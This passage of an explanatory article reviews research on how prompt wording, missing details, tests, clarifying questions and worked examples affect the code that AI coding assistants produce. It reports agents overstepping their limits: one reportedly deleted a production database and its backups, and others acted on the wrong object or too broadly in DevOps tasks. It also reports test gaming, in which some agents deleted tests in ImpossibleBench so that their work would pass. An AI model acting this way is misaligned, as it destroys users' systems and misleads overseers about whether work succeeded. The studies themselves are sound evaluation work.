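The researchers tested five open models: three from the Llama family, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning turned off, and a reasoning model based on DeepSeek R1. The tasks were 1,055 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 485 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models produced about 180,000 answers, but the significance tests used only the first run of each condition.

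On LiveCodeBench, the neutral prompt produced correct code more often than either prompt that applied pressure (p = 0.002 and p = 0.03). The other tactics, including flattery and appeals to friendship, did not differ significantly from neutral on correctness. The pressure prompts also led to more low-severity warnings from an automated security scanner. Pressuring a model is different from reminding it to write secure code, because the reminder adds a goal to the request.

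The effects were small. Tactics accounted for an estimated 1.5% of the variation in correctness and 2% of the variation in security warnings, after setting aside variation due to other factors (partial eta squared of 0.015 and 0.02). The largest differences between two tactics were 0.25 standard deviations for correctness and 0.30 for security warnings, and by convention 0.2 counts as small.

On SWE-bench Verified, prompting tactics had no significant effect on correctness (p = 0.45) or security warnings (p = 0.60), though pressure led to longer code. The choice of model mattered far more, with a partial eta squared of 0.11 for correctness. These null results are weak evidence that pressure is harmless in real projects, because the models struggled with the tasks whatever the tone, and even the strongest produced valid Python only 57% of the time.

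Deaconu and colleagues illustrate the LiveCodeBench result with two answers from Llama 3.1 to the same problem, which is to split a string into dictionary words with as few characters left over as possible. They present the neutral answer as correct and the pressured one as wrong, but both have bugs. Given the string "abcd" and the words "cd" and "abc", the neutral answer returns 2, although using "abc" leaves only one character over. The pair is therefore poor evidence that pressure made correct code incorrect, and that claim depends on the statistics instead.

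Framing may matter more when it changes what the agent has to do. The adviser role in SATISFIX, the method for catching weaker solutions, seemed to help GPT-5.6 Luna, but that role came with the specific job of reporting where the agent had departed from the task.

### What model makers advise

OpenAI and Anthropic now recommend shorter, plainer prompts. In OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) improved scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%, according to *Using GPT-5.6*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that older prompts often specify the process in too much detail, which can narrow the model's search for a solution. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according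 to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*.

These tests cover much newer models than the academic experiments, but they don't isolate the effect of phrasing. OpenAI's advice on leaner prompts covers repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together. The companies also ran the tests on their own products. Still, the results show that a long prompt can contain a lot of useless text.

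Advice on emphatic commands has reversed. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that developers once used commands like "CRITICAL: You MUST" because models called tools too rarely. With Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the same commands can cause too many calls, so Anthropic suggests "Use this tool when..." instead. It also recommends giving reasons for instructions. For example, a developer could replace "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. The model can then infer that other unpronounceable symbols are also a problem.

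Settings have largely replaced instructions to think step by step. In some of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, thinking is always on, and developers adjust its depth mainly with an effort parameter. OpenAI likewise says that GPT-5.6's pro mode, which uses more computation on each request, doesn't need an instruction to "think harder".

Older advice still circulates, however. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* lists chain-of-thought prompting as a technique and recommends prefilling, in which the developer writes the first words of the model's answer. But Anthropic's technical guide says its models have rejected prefilled requests with an error since the Claude 4.6 generation.

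The clearest conflict between advice and measured results is over personas. Anthropic still recommends giving Claude a role and says that "even a single sentence makes a difference", with a Python coding assistant as its example, but Khojah and colleagues found no significant effect on correctness. This may be partly because personas serve other purposes. Anthropic says that a role focuses the model's behavior and tone, and OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.1 recommends personas for personality and style, especially in customer-facing agents. A role could have these effects without making code more correct. Neither source establishes whether personas improve correctness in current models, because Anthropic's guide gives no measurements for its claim and the models Khojah and colleagues tested are now more than two years old.

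To test a prompt, OpenAI suggests that developers start with a version that works, remove one group of instructions at a time and rerun the same tests. This can reveal instructions that clearly help or hurt, but most teams have too few tasks to detect the small effects that phrasing typically has. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 53%, a developer would need more than 4,000 separate tasks for each wording. Running both wordings on the same tasks lowers that number, but usually not below several hundred. When two wordings contain the same facts, it is reasonable to use the shorter one without further testing.

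## Which details a request must state

Adding a missing fact to a request often makes the code more correct, while rewording the request rarely does. No request can state everything, so developers have to choose which facts to include. The choice depends on the kind of fact, because agents respond differently when different kinds are missing.

### Goal, setting and constraints

AM-Bench, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, divides the content of a request into three kinds:

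- **The goal** is the result the user wants, including what to deliver and what counts as finished.
- **The setting** covers the facts an agent needs to produce that result, such as where the data is and how to submit the output. (AM-Bench calls this "context", in a narrower sense than everything the model can see.)
- **Constraints** limit how the agent may get there. They cover what it may read or change, what needs approval and what must stay as it is.

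Suppose the developer of the task-management service wants a way to export tasks. A complete request might be: "Add an endpoint that exports a project's tasks as a CSV file, one row per task. Finished tasks are in the `archive` table, not in `tasks`. Leave out email addresses." Each sentence supplies one kind of information, and leaving one out would probably have these effects:

| What is missing | What the agent would probably do | How the developer would find out |
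|---|---|---|
| Goal: the CSV format | Return the data in the same format as the other endpoints, or stop and ask | By opening the result |
| Setting: the `archive` table | Search the code for finished tasks, or export only the open ones | From a long run or missing rows |
| Constraint: no email addresses | Export every column | Perhaps only when someone complains |

### What AM-Bench measured

Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two older benchmarks. Not all of them involve writing code; they include repairing a Python installation, setting folder permissions and compiling a sales report. Each task has one complete request and six weaker ones, in which the goal, setting or constraints are ambiguous or missing. For example, one task is to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal names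 the file but not what to do with it.

Five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), for a total of 20,160 runs. Completion means the agent produced the required output and carried out the required steps. Compliance means it respected all the constraints in the complete request, even those missing from the version it received. Success requires both.

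| Request | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Setting ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Setting missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
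| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

An unclear goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over requests where the goal was ambiguous and requests where it was missing. Some agents sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted, but nobody answered, so they counted as not finishing. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every agent that asked had received the complete request, the success rate with a missing goal would have been 36.6% instead of 12.5%.

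When the setting was unclear, each run used about 66,600 extra tokens, an increase of more than 60%, and success still fell by about 53 points. Most of the extra tokens probably went to searching. When GLM-5.3 ran in Codex with an ambiguous setting, it consulted irrelevant sources in 75% of the runs examined, compared with 1% when the request was complete.

Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73. An unclear constraint is the hardest gap to notice because the finished work looks right. An unclear goal tends to produce an unfinished or unexpected result, and an unclear setting tends to produce a long and expensive run. If an agent opens a confidential file while writing a correct report, the report is the same as if it hadn't, so the developer would have to read the log of its actions to find out. The agent is also unlikely to ask about the constraint,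 since it can carry on without an answer. By the same estimate as before, answering every question that agents asked would have raised compliance by less than five points.

The 73-point figure probably overstates the danger of merely leaving a rule out of a request. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete request forbids opening protected profiles, and the tool that opens one carries a warning that it isn't needed. The version with missing constraints removes both the rule and the warning, and tells the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". An agent that opened the profile was therefore following its instructions. The ambiguous versions also changed tool descriptions, so they don't isolate the effect of the request's wording either.

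### Guessing what to act on

A missing constraint matters more when the agent can delete things. In 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a test environment when it deleted the production database and its backups. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies such mistakes in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software.

They built 69 families of tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, each with one safe action. They then wrote 32 versions of each instruction, or 2,208 in total, by varying three things:

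- how clearly the instruction states the action (four levels);
- how precisely it identifies the object, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" (four levels);
- whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one, such as production (two levels).

The agents could act without asking for approval. A program compared the system's state before and after each run. The percentages below are shares of all runs, and one run can count as both "wrong object" and "too wide".

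| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong object | Too wide | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |

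The study's headline figure is that the agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. The instructions were deliberately vague, and three quarters of them didn't identify the object uniquely, so everyday rates could be much lower.

When an agent acted on an instruction that named the object exactly, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest descriptions of the object, that rate fell to 8.6%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. Moving the action to a shared system made almost no difference to how often agents acted or how well they did, so a developer can't count on an agent to be more careful in production.

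Agents asked more questions as the object became less clear, probably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier.

The easiest precaution is to name the exact object to change. "Delete the remote branch `tmp/login-test`" leaves much less to guess than "clean up the old branches". For deployment and infrastructure, Ji and colleagues also recommend requiring human approval. Agents acted too broadly in 60% to 77% of runs on those tasks, compared with at most 38% on the others. This is because a change to shared traffic rules or quotas affects more than the object the user named.

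### Can a vaguer request work better?

More detail doesn't always help. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, found many problems that models failed when given the original description but solved when given a vaguer one. They tested ten models, from CodeLlama 7B to GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on two benchmarks. HumanEval's problems have short descriptions, while the 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench also include value limits, format descriptions, and sample inputs and outputs.

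The table shows the average change in pass rate, in percentage points, for each way of making the descriptions worse.

| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| One constraint deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

The average changes on LiveCodeBench were small because newly solved problems offset most of the new failures. With vaguer wording, the average model newly failed 43 problems and newly solved 41. With a constraint deleted, it newly failed 39 and newly solved 29.

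Akli and colleagues propose that certain words or numbers trigger a memorized solution to a different problem. In one contest problem, the task is to find the length of the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest route between two cities. One model subtracted only the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. After the researchers deleted the line that limited road lengths to 10⁹, the model used the correct method. They suggest that the limit, together with a nearby warning about overflow, had led the model to a shortcut that works only when all roads meet at one city.

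They also read the 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a constraint was deleted. In 21 of them, they concluded that the constraint had led the model to read its input in the wrong format, and in 19, that it had suggested the wrong algorithm.

These explanations are plausible, but chance could account for much of the pattern. Each model answered each version once, and almost any change to a prompt can affect whether a model solves a borderline problem. Akli and colleagues' main evidence against chance is that some problems improved in several models. With vaguer words, 69 problems improved in at least two of the ten models, and with a constraint deleted, 27 did. But if each model's new passes were spread randomly across the 1,055 problems, about 58 and 31 problems, respectively, would improve in at least two models. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause.

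The benefit is even less likely to carry over to ordinary requests. Contest descriptions are repetitive, so a model missing one constraint can often work out what it needs from the samples, whereas a rule about email addresses may appear only in the request. Contest problems also have many similar published problems that a model could confuse them with, while a company's export format usually has none. Even on LiveCodeBench, deleting a constraint lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 4.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 1.5 points.

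Leaving out guesses about the implementation may still help. A request that names an unsuitable algorithm or the wrong cause of a bug can mislead an agent, and agents often accept a wrong diagnosis. But Akli and colleagues' results are not a good reason to leave out requirements.

### Putting tests in the request

A developer can write a requirement as a test that the agent can run. For the export endpoint, the test could create a finished task, request the CSV file, and check that the task appears and that no column contains an email address. Running the test would also show whether the code breaks a constraint.

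In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) tested five small models, including GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, on 148 hard tasks from BigCodeBench. Without tests in the prompt, the models passed 15.5% to 24.4% of tasks on the first attempt. With all the tests in the prompt, they passed 37.2% to 54.7%. The second range includes runs in which the prompt told the models not to use the tests, though they often used them anyway.

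The gain is large, but the tests in the prompt were also used to grade the code. The model may have understood the task better, or it may only have fitted its code to those cases. To find out which, a developer needs tests that the model hasn't seen.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes two benchmarks that show how relying on tests can go wrong. In SpecBench, agents do better on visible tests than on hidden ones that combine several features, and the gap grows with the size of the code. ImpossibleBench uses tests that contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut, and some agents deleted the tests.

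Tests that the assistant writes after the code may confirm its own misreading of the request, as *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) warns. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) instead suggests listing the rules and having a model write one test for each. It attributes the benefit to the content of the rules, not the list format. The developer therefore still has to know the rules, and writing them down is most of the work.

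### Having the assistant ask first

A developer who doesn't know what the request leaves out can tell the assistant to ask questions before it writes any code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-Clar* on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client who knew all the requirements. It then built the software without further help.

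Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, ran a similar experiment with bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. They removed some information from 250 reports and had one model ask questions before another, Seed OSS 36B, attempted the fix. The table shows the share of tasks solved in each study.

| Experiment | No questions | Questions first | All information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
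| SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| SWE-Clar, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Bug reports, questions from GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% |

Questions helped a great deal in both experiments, but a complete request helped more. The SWE-Clar gains are unusually large partly because the incomplete requests could leave out how to start the program or what output it should produce. The acceptance tests depended on those details, so an agent that guessed wrong would fail no matter how good its code was. Even with every requirement stated, the two models failed 25% and 29% of the tasks, and a better request is unlikely to fix many of those failures.

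The timing of questions mattered. When Li and colleagues let the agents keep asking questions while they coded, success fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The agents may have mixed up old assumptions with new answers. In the main experiment, the agents also tended to stop asking too soon. Across nine models, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements by the end of a typical conversation.

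Asking fewer questions can work just as well. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask for information that would help with the fix and that a user could realistically provide. It averaged 3.0 questions per report and led to a 36.8% success rate, about the same as GPT-5 with 5.1 questions. A good question asks for something the user can look up, such as the error trace. "What is the middleware execution order?" is a poor question because someone reporting a bug probably doesn't know.

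Without special methods, models fail to ask most of the questions they should. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming problems with known gaps. When the models decided for themselves whether to ask, they asked only 19% of the necessary questions. An older method, ClarifyGPT, asked 28%, but about five in six of its questions were not on the benchmark's list of necessary ones.

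CONTRA, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, tests whether the answer to a clarifying question would change what the program does. For each candidate question, it takes two plausible answers and writes three programs for each answer. It runs all six on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two answers lead to consistently different output. CONTRA asked only 38% of the necessary questions, and 45% of the questions it asked were necessary. It has to write at least six extra programs for every question that reaches this check.

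*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) similarly recommends asking for clarification when plausible readings of a request would lead to different behavior. If nobody is available to answer, it suggests limiting the agent to reversible actions.

A developer can apply the same check before sending a request, without running any programs. A detail matters if two reasonable answers would produce different results, and the request must state it if the agent couldn't find the answer by looking. In the export example, the agent could probably find the `archive` table in the data model, so stating it mainly saves time. But the code might not show that email addresses must stay out of the file, so the request has to include that rule.

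## Worked examples for unfamiliar libraries and languages

Even when a request includes every requirement, a model can fail because its training data contained little about the required library or language. Models learn function names and syntax from this data, which covers some languages far better than others. Kier, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, counted about 26 million public GitHub repositories for Python and about 2,000 for Pharo, a language inspired by Smalltalk. The training data may not include a company's private library, and it won't include a function released after training ended.

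A model in this position usually writes something anyway, borrowing a function name from a similar library or a loop from another language. A worked example can replace those guesses with facts. This one is for a function in diffusers, a Python library for AI models that generate images and other media:

```python
taps = kaiser_sinc_filter1d(kernel_size=65, cutoff=0.2, half_width=0.05)
audio_filter = taps.reshape(1, 1, -1)
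```

A model that understands signal processing could design this audio filter itself, but it couldn't work out the function's name or that `half_width` is the argument for the filter's transition width. The second line also shows how to reshape the result before applying it.

An example adds little when the model already handles the material well. In *PROBE* (2026), one worked example changed the pass rate by at most about one percentage point in C, C++, Java, Python and Rust. Examples can even make a model fail a problem it solves without them. In *FindStatBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B solved a standard combinatorics problem with no examples, but when given five, it wrote a different algorithm that failed on all five. Only three well-known problems accounted for the whole decline on that type of task, so this may be uncommon.

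### Examples compared with signatures

Liu and colleagues built NovelAPIBench to measure what a model needs to know about an unfamiliar function. They constructed the tasks in four steps:

1. They compared each Python library's last release before December 2023 with a recent one, and picked out functions and classes that were new or took different arguments.
2. For each, they assembled a signature (with a description of each argument), up to three usage examples, a prose explanation and the source code. GPT-5 mini wrote the examples.
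3. GPT-5 mini then wrote tasks in which the model fills a gap in a program. The task describes the result but doesn't name the function.
4. They kept a task only if the model under test failed it three times without help, and GPT-5 mini solved it at least once in three attempts with all the information.

The main experiment tested Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 1,670 tasks covering 856 functions and classes. To pass, the completed program had to run without errors and use the intended function the same way the reference solution did.

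| Information in the prompt | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Prose explanation | 3.2% |
| Function name only | 20.4% |
| Signature | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Examples | 67.2% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

The 0.8% is low because the researchers had already removed the tasks that the model could solve alone. Some programs also counted as failures because they did the job without calling the library function. For a developer who can name the function, 20.4% is a better starting point, and examples still add about 47 points.

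The prose explanations had a median length of 292 words, but when given only an explanation, the model called the right function in 14% of its answers. An explanation of how a filter works doesn't show how to call it. The signature helped by listing the arguments, and examples also showed what to pass in and how to use the result.

Larger models also did better with examples than with signatures. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B passed 80.0% of its tasks with examples and 59.3% with signatures. Examples were less effective at preventing execution failures. With all the information in the prompt, the 7B model passed 86.0% of easy tasks but only 44.4% of hard ones, which used the same functions in longer programs.

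### When a known function changes

The main experiment gave examples an advantage, because GPT-5 mini had written the tasks from those same examples. In 85% of tasks, at least one example used exactly the same named arguments as the solution. A developer's example will often match the task less closely, so Liu and colleagues generated new examples and repeated the test on 1,617 tasks.

The pass rate with fresh examples was 61.0%, still 16.5 points higher than with signatures. The lead was 21.8 points for newly introduced functions. But for existing functions that had changed, the pass rate was 8.0 points lower with fresh examples than with signatures (287 tasks, 95% confidence interval 1.8 to 14.2 points).

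One of the changed functions, also in diffusers, computes position data for a grid of image patches. It used to take two arguments and return a NumPy array. A newer version added a third, `output_type`, which can make it return a PyTorch tensor instead. The task asks for a tensor. Suppose the prompt contains a correct example that doesn't happen to use the new argument:

```python
# Example in the prompt: valid, but returns a NumPy array
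emb = get_2d_sincos_pos_embed_from_grid(embed_dim=32, grid=grid)

# What the task needs
emb = get_2d_sincos_pos_embed_from_grid(
    embed_dim=64, grid=grid, output_type="pt")
```

Almost any example of a new function shows its name and basic pattern of use, which is what the model needs. When a function has changed, the model mainly needs the change, and an example can miss it because it shows only the arguments it uses. If a function gains an optional third argument, for instance, an example that passes only the first two repeats a call the model may already get right and omits the new argument, whereas the signature lists all three.

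Supplying the function signature along with fresh examples is a low-effort solution. Compared with fresh examples alone, it raised the pass rate by 15.0 points for changed functions and 2.1 points for new ones.

### Teaching a new language

An unfamiliar language is a bigger problem than an unfamiliar function, because the model can make a mistake on any line. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Cangjie, which came out in 2024 as the native language for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS. Their benchmark, CangjieBench, contains 248 tasks that they translated by hand from two Python benchmarks. Six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, attempted each task once per method.

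Without help, most models produced almost nothing that compiled. About 83% of the failures contained syntax from another language, such as Python's `if x > 0:`, where Cangjie requires parentheses around the condition. The models generally seemed able to produce a suitable algorithm but couldn't write it in Cangjie.

Cheng and colleagues compared three additions to the prompt. One was a 2,146-token grammar reference covering 20 topics, such as loops, strings and classes. For the other two, a keyword search retrieved three passages, from public Cangjie code in one case and the official documentation in the other. The table shows the results when models worked from a written description. The last column combines the paper's failure counts and error shares.

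| Added to the prompt | Pass rate, six models | Pass rate, GPT-5 | Foreign syntax, share of failures | Foreign syntax, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0% | 4.8% | 84% | 80% |
| Grammar reference | 36.6% | 50.4% | 30% | 19% |
| Retrieved code | 17.4% | 33.9% | 57% | 47% |
| Retrieved documentation | 16.8% | 26.2% | 61% | 51% |

Rules work well for teaching a model syntax. The rule "Put the condition in parentheses" applies to every `if` and `while`, whereas an example covers only the constructs it contains, and the model has to work out which of the example's features are required. In one task, the search returned valid Cangjie code unrelated to the problem, and the model still wrote `while i < n` without parentheses.

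Unlike syntax, the names of library functions can't be worked out from general rules. Once models had the grammar reference, errors with library functions became the largest group, at about 35% of failures. Many of those errors had probably been there before but went unnoticed because syntax errors stopped the code from compiling. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a grammar reference and adding short, compiler-checked examples for the library functions that cause trouble.

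But the experiment doesn't prove that rules beat good examples, because people chose the contents of the grammar reference while a search engine selected the code, often badly. In NovelAPIBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's pass rate fell from 67.2% to 44.8% when a search engine selected the examples. Even when the search found the right function, the model scored about 13 points lower than when it was given only that function's full set of examples. A fairer test for Cangjie would compare the grammar reference with 2,146 tokens of hand-picked code.

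A coding agent can find some of this material itself. With access to the documentation and the compiler, GPT-5 in Codex passed 66.9% of the tasks, but it used roughly 80 times as many tokens as a single request with the grammar reference. The three other agent setups, which used weaker models, passed 19% to 32%. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) reports a similar benefit on a separate Cangjie benchmark, where an agent that explored documentation and checked its code beat both retrieval and fine-tuning (further training of the model). Cheng and colleagues did not test giving agents the grammar reference too, which would be an obvious way to reduce how much documentation they read.

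In another test, models received a correct Python solution to translate into the target language, and the results were mixed. GPT-5 with the grammar reference fell from 50.4% to 37.9%. Most of the additional failures were programs that didn't compile, apparently because the Python code drew the model back toward Python syntax. Other models' scores changed less, some rising and some falling. GPT-5 in Codex improved from 66.9% to 77.0%, perhaps because it could use the compiler's errors to correct the syntax.

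### How many examples to give

*Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most specific answer. Solidity is the main language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The researchers asked three small open models to write entire contracts from short descriptions, with zero to four randomly chosen contracts as examples. All three models did best with two examples.

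| Model | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 8.0 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 18.8 | 22.2 |

These are BLEU scores, which measure on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short sequences of text the generated contract shares with a human-written one. A second similarity score, designed for Solidity, also peaked at two examples. Both scores declined with three or four examples. The researchers suspect that irrelevant details and conflicting styles in the extra contracts caused the decline. Four examples take up roughly 7,000 tokens, at about 1,700 per contract.

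Choosing relevant examples mattered more than adding a third or fourth. When a search selected contracts with similar descriptions as examples, Qwen's best score rose from 22.2 to 32.0, again with two examples. The best number of examples for CodeLlama rose to three. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) also found that a fixed set of examples could severely disrupt larger models' Java code, while examples retrieved for the specific task restored it.

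Text similarity is a poor measure of correctness. A contract can score higher because its layout matches the examples and still contain a security hole. *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026) found that retrieved examples could bring code closer to the target style without consistently making it work better.

The limit of two examples should not be treated as fixed for current models, since even older models with long context windows could benefit from more. In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) had three Gemini models translate programs between six common languages with 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 random examples. With 25 examples, 61.8% of translations compiled for both Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 53.8% and 57.4% respectively with none. With 625, the rates for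 all three models were between 54% and 58%, and the estimated cost per translation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was more than 21 times the cost with 25.

The Gemini models are old now, and they already knew the languages, so 25 isn't a number to aim for either. The more durable finding is that performance peaked early and then declined. One or two relevant examples are a sensible start, and a third is worth adding if it shows something the others don't.

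### Outdated examples

An example can also be out of date. Assistants that retrieve code from a saved index may supply an outdated version of a function, and a developer may paste in an old snippet. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of outdated code using 17 functions whose arguments had changed, drawn from five Python projects including Flask and Requests. The models had to write a short piece of code that called the function. They saw its current definition, its old one or neither, and were not told whether a definition was current.

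| Definition shown | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: correct calls | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: outdated calls | GPT-4.1 mini: correct calls | GPT-4.1 mini: outdated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 17 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Old | 0 | 15 | 1 | 13 |

The old definition barely changed the number of correct calls, because the models almost always failed without help, but it did change the type of mistake. Calls written without a definition matched neither version of the library, while most of those written with the old definition matched the old version. In rich, a library for formatting terminal text, one function had gone from two arguments to three, and the model supplied two. A reviewer who remembers the old version could easily miss the missing argument.

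When the prompt contained both the old and current definitions, outdated calls fell to 4 of 17 for Qwen and 5 of 17 for GPT-4.1 mini, regardless of which definition came first. Including current information therefore helps even if some old material remains, though removing the old material is safer.

The experiment is small and somewhat artificial. The researchers chose only tasks that Qwen had passed with the current definition, so its perfect score in that row was expected. They prompted the models to rely on the retrieved code, and they checked the form of each call without running it. In their pilot tests, strong models could ignore misleading snippets when the task named the intended function or library version. An agent that opens the current source file should also be less likely to be misled than a model that sees only an old snippet.

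### What to put in an example

These experiments mostly used small or older models, so the gains may differ in size for the strongest assistants of late 2026. The reasons for the gains should still apply to a private library or a very recent release that the assistant can't look up. A developer can check whether an example is needed by requesting a small program without one. If the program works, the example is probably unnecessary. Invented function names, wrong arguments or syntax from another language are signs that the assistant needs one.

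A good example then meets these criteria:

- It performs nearly the same operation as the task, in the same language. An unrelated program from the same project is a weaker choice.
- It runs on the version the project uses, and the prompt names that version.
- It includes the import, the call and the next use of the result, since models make mistakes in all three places.
- The function's current signature accompanies it. If the function has changed, the example uses the new argument.
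- It is short enough that most of its lines are relevant. For a new language, a compact list of syntax rules comes first.

For the changed diffusers function, all of this fits in a few lines:

```python
# diffusers 0.38.0
# Arguments: embed_dim, grid, output_type
# output_type is new: NumPy array by default, "pt" for a PyTorch tensor
from diffusers.models.embeddings import get_2d_sincos_pos_embed_from_grid

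emb = get_2d_sincos_pos_embed_from_grid(
    embed_dim=32, grid=grid, output_type="pt")
features = torch.cat([patches, emb], dim=1)
```

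## How assistants copy the code around them

A coding agent gets examples from the repository even when nobody supplies any. Before it writes a new endpoint, it usually opens a few existing ones, which enter its context just as a pasted sample would. The new code then tends to resemble the old. An agent may copy precedent, the way a repository's code already does something, whether or not anyone still wants it done that way.

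Copying is often useful, because a project is easier to maintain when similar parts work alike. But existing code rarely shows why earlier developers made their choices. An agent can't tell from `"id": task.id` whether another program depends on numeric identifiers or whether someone just wrote the shortest thing that worked. And if a developer forgot a safety check, nothing in the code shows that it belongs there.

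### Copied bugs before coding agents

In 2021, Chen and colleagues found this problem in Codex, an OpenAI code-completion model that shares its name with the later harness. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, such as a loop that ran one step too far or a one-character typo, Codex wrote buggier code than when the prompt's code was clean. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap was wider in larger models. The researchers thought buggy prompts had this effect because training had taught Codex to continue a text in the most likely way, and buggy code is likely to be followed by more buggy code.

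A model can also repeat a bug that appears nowhere in its context. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, collected 546 bugs that developers had since fixed in open-source Java projects. They had seven models continue the code that came before each faulty line. In one task, the line should have used an object called `p2`, but GPT-3.5 wrote `p1`, as the original programmer had. On average, the models' lines resembled the original bug about as often as the fix. Of GPT-4o's 184 faulty lines, 152 matched the original bug exactly. The paper gives an average of 44% for this share across all seven models, though the counts in its results work out to about 40%.

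Guo and colleagues attribute these matches to memorized training data, since the projects are public. Tidying a repository can prevent bugs that the model would otherwise copy from neighboring files, but not bugs it memorized during training.

### A number or a string

The task endpoint from earlier sections comes from an experiment on this kind of copying. Zhu and colleagues studied choices where either version of the code works, such as returning an identifier as the number 1 or the string "1". Since the hidden tests accept both, a separate program recorded which one the agent used. They tested six such choices with four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex. They ran every combination 15 times, for a total of 5,625 runs, including 1,620 in real open-source projects.

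The researchers changed the existing code in three steps:

1. **Remove every endpoint.** With nothing to imitate, the agents shared the same default for each choice and used it in 359 of 360 runs. These defaults were the most direct options in Python and Flask, the framework that the service uses.
2. **Put all six endpoints back, written the other way.** The agents now followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. (The matching figures are a coincidence.) For identifiers, all 60 runs switched from `task.id` to `str(task.id)`.
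3. **Mix the two versions.** Some endpoint files used one version and some the other, as in a project that has changed its conventions over time.

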